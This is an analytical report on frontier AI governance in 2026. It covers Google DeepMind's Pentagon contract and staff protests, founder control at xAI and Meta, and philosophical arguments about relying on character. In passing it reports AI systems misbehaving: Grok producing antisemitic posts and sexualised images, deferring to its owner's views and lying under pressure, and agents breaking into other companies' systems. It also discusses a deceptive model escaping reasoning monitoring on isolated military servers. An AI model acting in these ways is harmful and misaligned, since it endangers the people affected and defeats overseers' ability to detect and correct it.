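His argument is plausible but probably too strong. OpenAI dislikes Anthropic but has matched its proposals, most likely because OpenAI's own staff and the public expected it to. So far, rivals have mostly copied measures that put them at little competitive disadvantage, such as publishing a framework or admitting a few evaluators. Amodei now wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable successors. Anthropic is trying 14 days. A developer that adopted the full period alone could lose most of its lead.

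## Google DeepMind and the Pentagon contract

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold their London AI laboratory, DeepMind, to Google in 2014. They wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want one company to have sole control of any AGI they built, so Google promised an ethics board to oversee the technology. Hassabis has described a second condition, that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026, quotes this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

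Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board or what it decided, if anything. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, so that Google could not run a future AGI purely for profit. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

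The military condition had a weakness from the start. The founders got Google to agree to it when they sold the company, but they then became Google's employees. As far as outsiders know, nobody independent of Google had the right to enforce it.

### How Google dropped its ban on weapons

In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google abandoned the project and published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also dropped its bid for another Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion.

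That year DeepMind signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

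In an interview after the change but before the 2026 Pentagon contract, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He argued that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have removed the bans without changing the principles. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 principles did include that test, but they also listed weapons and surveillance separately as things Google would not do. Without the list, executives could decide each case on its merits.

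### Turner's attempt to stop the contract

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, describes a campaign that began in January. After federal officers shot two people dead in Minneapolis, he asked Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies. In late February he learned that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, terms that Anthropic refused.

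Turner guessed that Pichai would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to Dean, whom Google could hardly replace. Dean was Google's 30th employee and helped lead work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal, and about 250 colleagues signed. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to some officials' fear that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018.

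The petition, the brief and the officials' doubts all appeared in the press. The private conversations that follow rest on Turner alone.

Turner says that throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He did not believe them, and circulated a memo citing Google's many government contracts, its antitrust troubles and its weakened principles. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and brought a 25-page draft of contract terms and oversight rules. He suggested that Dean run a new review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner won't disclose the rest of the conversation.

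On 1 April Turner sent a message to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. The two senior staff never gave him an answer. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about.

On 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Turner signed too, though he hadn't organised the letter and thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit. Google signed the contract the same day. Turner says the company never announced it internally and he found out from a group chat at 11.45 that night. He left on 9 June without another job.

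### What Google agreed to

Most public information about the contract's terms comes from The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon may use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". But Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems in a similar deal.

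Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who also assessed Anthropic's draft bill, said that the phrase "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so a use it appears to forbid would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between choosing a target and firing.

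Google called the contract an extension of an agreement from the previous November and said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Management told staff that it was providing access to commercial models on industry-standard terms, which it considered a responsible way to support national security. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, which cover military dealings with Google and three of its rivals.

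On 11 February, only weeks before Turner's petition, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. Reviewers could assess that project because they knew what it was for. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon does not have to tell Google how it uses the models, so reviewers may have nothing to assess.

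### Where authority was missing

Several people inside Google seem to have wanted the company to keep its earlier promises, but none of them is known to have had a veto.

Dean's public conduct suggests he was sincere, since he broke with his company's silence to support a competitor. But his power over the contract came mainly from being able to resign. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to. This is weak evidence, because Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected binding limits. Dean could have threatened to resign and failed to persuade Pichai, and the contract would have been the same.

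Dean left on 5 August with several colleagues to start a company that Google will invest in. Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman the same day, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports both changes. No public evidence connects Dean's departure to the contract.

Hassabis ran the lab that built the models, but he had failed to get the legal structure that might have given the lab a say in how they were used. He may also have supported the deal by then, given his remarks about working with governments. The policy staff could evaluate Turner's draft but could not make Google adopt it, and the 600 employees could only make requests of the company.

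Pichai could have refused the contract, but he was also responsible for Google's other government sales and its antitrust cases, and he had just seen how the administration treated Anthropic. The final decision on the laboratory's objections therefore rested with someone who had to weigh them against the interests of the whole company. Giving a second executive, without those other responsibilities, the power to block the contract would have changed how that decision was made.

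### Governing by personal trust

Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, why he stopped seeking formal guarantees. He had wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, without depending on anyone's goodwill. He came to think that a safety oversight board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that a charter written years in advance would set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

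OpenAI's experience in 2023 partly supports this view, because its board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. But Turner argues that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and is also influenced by shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the job. Nobody outside can see what that person did. Turner also notes that Hassabis embraced trust only after Pichai had turned down the alternative.

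Turner concedes that Hassabis's influence may have prevented something worse. But private influence leaves little trace, so employees cannot tell whether it is working. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership.

Turner's draft would have reduced the need for trust but not removed it. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to advise on military contracts, with two seats for the cloud division that sells them. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. He could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found.

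These rules would have made it harder to abandon a promise quietly, but they might not have passed the turnover test. Turner's plan depended on a reasonable chief scientist, and Dean left less than five months after their lunch. Hassabis then added the title of chief scientist at Google's parent company, so he might have gained the power to appoint the reviewers even though Turner was criticising his judgment.

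### Promises and changed circumstances

The people who ended Google's commitments on weapons had the authority to do so, but the employees who had relied on those commitments had no say. This does not prove bad faith, since a company may have good reasons to revise a promise after seven or eleven years. Hassabis argued that the world had become much more dangerous.

Turner objects that a rule to do whatever has benefits that far outweigh its harms prohibits nothing in advance. He thinks that people who signed the 2018 weapons pledge should explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave. The first two require very little sacrifice. Hassabis came close to admitting that he no longer held to the pledge when he gave reasons for removing the bans, but he then confused matters by denying that anything had changed.

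Turner contrasts Google with Anthropic, where he believes ethics won. However, Anthropic had just dropped its own pledge to pause development. A better arrangement would let either company revise a commitment only after public notice, a stated reason and the agreement of someone who does not gain from the change.

### The case for supplying democratic governments

Hassabis defended the 2025 change by saying that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. If authoritarian states adopt AI in their armed forces and democracies can't get the best models, democracies may become less able to defend themselves or their allies. Elected governments, which courts and legislatures can hold to account, also have a better claim than a technology executive to decide how a country fights. Refusing the contract may change little, because xAI also has a classified contract. One reader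 of the LessWrong copy of *Why I Left Google DeepMind* argued that defying the administration would mostly lose Google money and conscientious staff.

These are good reasons to work with the military, but weaker reasons to accept every lawful use. Turner's draft would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work. It would have restricted only targeting without human control and profiling of people not already under investigation. He also points out that surveillance law predates modern AI, so some forms of mass profiling may be legal only because legislators have not considered them.

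The argument from democratic accountability is harder to answer, because a supplier that can veto operations during a war has power that voters never gave it. But a company can decline to sell for certain purposes before it signs a contract, and the government can then buy elsewhere. If Google's leaders had concluded that the case for supplying the Pentagon outweighed their old pledges, they could have told their employees so before signing.

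### Objections to war and objections about catastrophe

Most of the protest at Google was about what soldiers and officials might deliberately do with its models. Liguori, who resigned in October 2026 after three years, said the technology makes it "easier to escalate the brutality of war", according to Mint. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government.

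Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who resigned earlier that month, added the more technical objection that current models are "not robust enough" for military and classified settings. Even strong supporters of arming democracies should care about this, since an unreliable model endangers the soldiers who use it.

Turner also warns about models that turn against their users. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's written reasoning, but Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on isolated servers, where Google's specialists can't read that reasoning and the military may have nobody trained to do it. A deceptive model would then be weakly supervised while having access to powerful people and infrastructure. Turner is guessing about the technical arrangements, but classified networks do have to be isolated from commercial ones.

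The objections to the contract call for different remedies. Limits on targeting would satisfy many critics of autonomous weapons but would not make a deceptive model easier to catch. A trained military team that monitored the model's reasoning would reduce that danger but would not satisfy people who think Google should not help wage war at all.

### The responsibility team moves

In August 2026, the month Hassabis gave up day-to-day control, Google decided to move about 90 people on its responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. These employees test models for risks such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and study how chatbots affect their users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that they would join the division that handles lobbying and public policy in early September. Some staff feared that the team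 would lose independence and find it harder to identify dangers in new models.

Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its models and products. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, promised that its work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. She also said the company would still support publishing its research.

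The move could help by taking Google's testers out of the laboratory that is hurrying to finish the models. The board that investigated the Columbia accident similarly wanted safety staff to be independent of the shuttle programme. But lobbyists also have reasons to dislike an alarming test result, especially while they are trying to persuade a government that the company is safe. King's assurances cover the team's resources but not who can overrule its findings, which matters at least as much.

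### Resignations and a lifetime ban on criticism

The contract continued to cause trouble at Google after Turner left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). DeepMind's British staff had voted in May to form a union because of the military contracts, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's AI, Fortune reported. But Google's founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, so other shareholders cannot force a change.

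Insiders interviewed for Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) gave several reasons for low morale, including a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", delayed models and the loss of senior people. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by late October the BBC had found other staff who had left or were preparing to leave. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies.

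Liguori said colleagues were "scared of retaliation". Google says its policies prohibit retaliation and that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns. Kirsch said publicly in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of the contract and still worked at Google more than five months later, so open criticism did not automatically lead to dismissal.

Both had reason to fear criticising Google after they left. On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her from doing so for the rest of her life. Kirsch published the same clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, and complained that it made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. He says he raised this formally in September and nothing changed. British law overrides such clauses for some disclosures in the public interest, but employees may not know whether theirs would qualify. One employee told The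 Washington Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

Other British staff then found the clause in their own contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, they want to be free to warn the public about the risks of AI in general, so the dispute extends well beyond the Pentagon contract.

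On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that the company had removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it released most former employees from similar agreements. Google's current managers may well keep their word, but their successors could enforce a clause still in the contracts. Google would lose almost nothing by removing the clause if it does not intend to use it.

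## Founder control at xAI and Meta

At Meta and xAI, the person who controls the shareholder vote also runs the company. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook, now Meta, in 2004, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Google's founders also hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, but they leave Sundar Pichai to run it. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman, although he returned within days. If Meta's directors tried to dismiss Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them, and the directors above Musk have no power to dismiss him.

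### How the founders keep control

The Class A shares that Meta sells to the public have one vote each, while Zuckerberg's Class B shares have ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), on 1 April he held 99.8 per cent of the Class B shares and 60.8 per cent of all votes, although he owned about 13.5 per cent of the company's stock. A proposal to give every share one vote failed in 2024, although its supporters calculate that 84 per cent of outside shareholders backed it, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Barchart (2026) reports that outside investors' proposals lost again in May 2026.

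Musk now controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the listing, stated that he would hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes afterwards. He holds more than 90 per cent of the Class B votes, which elect just over half of the directors. Only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Public pension officials complained that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to lose his job, according to Fortune (2026).

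Musk's votes include those from 1.3 billion restricted shares he has not yet earned. These shares carry about a fifth of all votes in the company, by the filing's share counts. To keep most of them, he has to raise SpaceX's market value and establish a colony of at least a million people on Mars.

xAI once had a weak legal counterweight to its owner. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, the legal form that OpenAI's for-profit arm later took. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

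Both companies defend founder control as a way to think further ahead. Musk told The Economist in July that he needed it to focus on the next five to ten years, according to Webull, and Meta's board gives much the same reason for keeping two classes of shares. Founder control could help safety, since a safety delay lowers revenue now to prevent a harm that might come much later. But nobody can overturn Musk at SpaceX, and he has himself given a good reason for limiting such control. In early 2024 he wrote on X that he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla to develop AI there, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

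### Grok 4 and the late safety report

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, published antisemitic posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, but did not publish the safety report that usually accompanies a major launch.

Researchers at rival companies objected in public, which they rarely do. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without documentation "reckless". OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a safety report that April, and Google had published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Marks acknowledged problems with the other developers' practices, but said they at least tested their models and documented what they found.

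Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results and chose not to release them at launch. The company apologised for the "MechaHitler" posts and blamed them on a faulty update to the instructions around the chatbot, not on the underlying model. It also corrected Grok 4 after users noticed that the model searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should look for its maker's.

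xAI published a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On the same day it published a finished safety framework, which it had promised for May. One of the framework's limits concerned a test of how often a model lies under pressure. xAI would accept a rate below 50 per cent, and Grok 4 scored 43. Because the limit and the result appeared together, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had chosen the limit before it saw the score.

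No director or committee is known to have insisted on a report before the launch. California's SB 53 now requires such reports from large developers, so xAI could not legally omit one there again.

### The image scandal and the people who left

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, used a sample to estimate that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

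Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors and that Grok was supposed to refuse illegal requests. X first restricted image generation to paying customers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, so the change seems to have come from government pressure rather than from anyone inside the company.

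CNN reported that, in the weeks before the scandal, Musk had told staff he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced they were leaving, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. They gave no reasons, so their departures do not prove that they objected to Musk's instructions. xAI sent CNN an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

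By February half of xAI's founders had left too. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports complaints that former employees made anonymously to The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Another common complaint was that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with its rivals. The article also quotes the line "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", which describes the opposite of psychological safety. Musk, however, said that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

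Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, has made similar complaints in court. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, days before the listing, alleging that they had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, and he now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says he repeatedly criticised xAI for not prioritising safety and feared that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the complaint, he presents himself as a whistleblower and argues that xAI's neglect may have violated rules on consumer protection, unfair business practices and explosives. The companies had not commented when that summary appeared, and the allegations remain untested.

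The public record shows that xAI's safety report was late and that the company restricted its image tool only after a scandal. This evidence doesn't depend on the anonymous sources or the plaintiff, who may all have grievances. Outside reviewers at the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI seventh in July 2026, down from fourth, according to Axios.

### What Meta let its chatbots say to children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which contained guidelines for staff on what the company's chatbots could say. Under the guidelines, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also write an argument that black people are less intelligent than white people.

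Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages on romance with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages had been erroneous and had conflicted with Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Former employees told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about releasing digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on their account. Reuters did not report that Zuckerberg had approved the document. If the former employees' account is accurate, though, staff who wrote permissive rules were doing roughly what the founder had asked, and they could not overrule him.

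In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the state, Zuckerberg had rejected staff proposals for tighter controls on minors' use of AI companions. Stone accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly, and said that even these showed Zuckerberg had directed that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Both accounts may be true, since he could have kept explicit chatbots from younger users and still wanted looser rules than his staff did.

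The chief ethicist's approval is perhaps the most worrying part of the case. Meta had a formal process that also involved several departments, and it still produced rules the company disowned as soon as a journalist read them. Requiring more people to approve rules does little good if they all share the same assumptions or expect the founder to want approval.

### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg has also used his power to delay a release. On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed a model in its Muse family by several months for extra safety testing and security reviews. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also said outside experts and critics were reviewing the work of Meta's AI laboratory.

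A delay of several months would be longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, and perhaps longer than Anthropic's six weeks. But those companies stopped or postponed training, while Zuckerberg described postponing a release, and a developer can still train and use its models internally before releasing them. Outsiders also have to rely on his explanation of the reason for a delay. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed an earlier model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A delay can serve both safety and performance, and a company gives up less by delaying a model that is not yet good enough to beat its rivals.

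Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* summarises his view that a developer that thinks its model is unsafe should hold it back without waiting for its competitors. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that he thinks developers already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe and aligned with its users. He expects customers to abandon a model that doesn't do what they intend, and a company whose model causes harm to face lawsuits and large losses.

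He is right that a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to be careful. The incentives he describes also work fairly well when the customer is the person harmed and can recognise the harm, but less well when customers like the harmful behaviour. Many users enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, and a lonely teenager may prefer a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Meta had the same incentives when its staff approved the chatbot standards.

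Customers also have little reason to punish a developer for risks to other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems. A lawsuit can compensate a company for such harm, but no court could remedy a catastrophe that destroyed the developer along with everyone else.

Zuckerberg added that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its internal systems. He considers this safer and suggested that other developers could offer similar guarantees. This is a useful idea because some of the worst failures in 2026 happened inside laboratories. But a company as large as Meta could do a great deal of internal AI research with a small fraction of its computing power, so a guarantee would need to limit the total computing power used for that research as well as its share.

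Zuckerberg's advice to delay even if other developers don't is also easier for him to follow than for most chief executives. Meta's investors can't dismiss him for delaying, and because he owns about 13.5 per cent of the stock, other shareholders bear most of the cost, as they would most of the loss from a disaster.

### What a secure founder still has to fear

A founder who controls a company still faces pressure from its share price, because a low price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid in shares. By early August SpaceX's shares had fallen by roughly half from their peak, as Fortune (2026) reported. They dropped more than 8 per cent in late trading on 4 August after the company disclosed capital spending billions of dollars above analysts' forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Musk's position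 was never in doubt. When Meta's shares collapsed in 2022, Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 employees but kept spending heavily on virtual reality, even though many investors disliked the spending.

Controlling founders can accept a loss that might get another chief executive fired, but only if they want to. Production pressure can also come from the founder. Musk wanted xAI to move faster, and nobody had to threaten him. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter that asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months.

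The danger of founder control is that a founder's mistake lasts until the founder notices it. Staff can object or resign, but many of the people who might have corrected Musk have left xAI, and those who remain know that he wants fewer restrictions. He may also have little time to listen, since he runs Tesla as well. The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that SpaceX protects his positions there without requiring him to spend any set amount of time on them.

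Musk's co-founders at OpenAI foresaw this problem in 2017, when he was negotiating for control of its planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever warned him in an email that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had proposed that his control would shrink as the board grew, but SpaceX's charter has no such provision.

### What happens when the founder goes

Little would stop a successor from changing Musk's or Zuckerberg's approach to safety. Zuckerberg's delay was a decision about one model, and a successor could treat the next one differently. A successor at xAI could publish safety reports on time and rebuild the safety team, or could remove the restrictions X announced in January, as far as the law allowed.

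The founder's extra votes may remain in force after his death. SpaceX's Class B shares lose their extra votes if sold, but not if transferred to the owner's relatives or certain trusts. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect that if Musk died or became unable to run the company, control would pass to his heirs or to the people who manage his trusts. The prospectus doesn't identify these people, so investors can't judge the character of the next person who might control xAI. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) urged SpaceX to adopt a single class of voting stock, or at least to set a date when the extra votes would expire. It recommends that they expire after seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them, but SpaceX's filing set no date.

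If the extra votes disappeared instead, ordinary shareholders could then replace a reckless chief executive, but also a careful one who kept delaying products. Anthropic plans a middle course, in which the founders' special share expires but the trust remains.

In 2012 Facebook told investors that if Zuckerberg died while in control, that control could pass to someone he had chosen. In 2016 its board proposed a limit on his control, under which his Class B shares would lose their extra votes if he stopped leading the company. The proposal was part of a plan to issue new non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth without giving up control. Shareholders sued over the new shares, and Facebook dropped the whole plan in 2017.

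## Arguments for and against relying on good character

Nobody inside Meta or SpaceX can overrule the founder, so the safety of each company's AI depends heavily on his character. The other frontier developers have more formal checks, but outcomes there have still often depended on whether a few people would accept a loss. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how far an institution should rely on people's good character. Psychologists have tested whether good dispositions survive even mild pressure, and their results are more mixed than either side of that argument usually admits.

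### Why rules need good people

The case for relying on character has four steps:

1. Rules are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation that a new technology will create, so someone has to decide the cases the rules leave out. OpenAI had no rule for what to do when its testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.
2. Many decisions are fast and secret. Staff who receive an alert at night must decide whether a test can continue, and no regulator or journalist is watching.
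3. Outsiders know less than insiders. A regulator that depends on a company's staff for test results can't act on a result that nobody passes on.
4. People who don't care about a rule can get round it. They can run a compulsory test in a way that is unlikely to find anything, then file the report on time.

The argument shows that any set of rules needs at least some people who would act well when nobody is watching, but not that good character is enough or that anyone can tell who has it. Its second and third steps even count against relying on character, because the same secrecy that makes a trustworthy leader so valuable makes an untrustworthy one harder to detect. Alex Turner made this complaint about Google DeepMind, where employees had to trust in private influence they couldn't observe.

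### Hume's knaves and Madison's rival ambitions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended the opposite policy in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He wrote that when people design a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his private interest, and that they should arrange the offices so that even a knave serves the public. Hume thought that citizens protected only by their rulers' goodwill have no protection at all.

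Hume thought it true in politics, but "false in fact", that every man must be supposed a knave. He explained the difference by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains individuals because they dislike disapproval. But members of a party can count on their own side's approval for anything that helps it, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents' criticism. A voting body also follows its majority, so if self-interest sways most members, an honest minority cannot change the result.

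An AI company resembles Hume's party in some ways. Its employees often own shares in it and may believe the world is safer if it wins, so a manager who presses ahead with a launch can expect plenty of approval from them.

Hume also saw a problem with giving power to one person, because leaders differ in ambition, ability and courage, and an amount of power that suits one may be far too much for the next. This is an older form of the turnover test. The US nuclear navy dealt with the problem by giving Rickover's successors a fixed term and two superiors.

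Alexander Hamilton borrowed the maxim from Hume, and James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), explained how the proposed US Constitution would put a similar idea into practice. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Elections would be the main control on the government, but he thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also needed. He wanted each branch to have the power to resist the others, and its members to have a personal motive to do so. For this to work, members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on them for pay.

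Frontier developers mostly fall short of these conditions. OpenAI's foundation and company boards have nearly the same members, so neither has much reason to resist the other. Anthropic's trustees do better because they choose their own successors and have no financial interest in the company. But Madison expected officeholders to defend their powers out of ambition, and a trustee whose career lies elsewhere may lack that motive.

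He also worried that someone who held a veto alone might not dare to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis, so he wanted the veto holder to have allies inside the stronger body. By that reasoning, the OpenAI committee that can halt a release would be more effective if some senior researchers had their own reasons to support it.

A company also lacks what Madison considered the main control on government, since the people who bear its risks can't vote its leaders out. It therefore has to rely almost entirely on what he called "auxiliary precautions".

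### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

Hume's maxim works best if a rule restrains knaves without changing decent people. But the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws based on distrust can destroy people's goodwill towards the state. This is an example of crowding out, in which rules or payments meant to make people act well weaken their own motive to do so. Frey still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploiters, so he objected more to the distrust behind the rules than to the rules themselves.

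*Corporate Governance for Crooks?* (2005) extends the argument to companies. It predicts that the usual response to corporate scandals, monitoring and punishing managers more, will only reinforce their selfishness. It recommends selecting employees who care about others, relying less on performance pay and giving staff a bigger role in governance. Even a company that followed this advice would need controls against honest mistakes, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed.

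The most famous evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine after week 16. The other four never had one. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

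| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt at first that they shouldn't exploit a teacher's kindness, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Or they may have been selfish all along, but feared some unknown penalty, such as losing the child's place. They would then have learned from the fine that nothing worse than paying 10 shekels would happen.

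The data were not enough to decide between these explanations, and only the first involves crowding out. The second matters to regulators too, because a company can learn from a small penalty that it has little to fear.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, adapted the experiment as an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Metcalf and colleagues also found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. They acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may not know what they would do when work overruns.

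### When a rule helps people who want to act well

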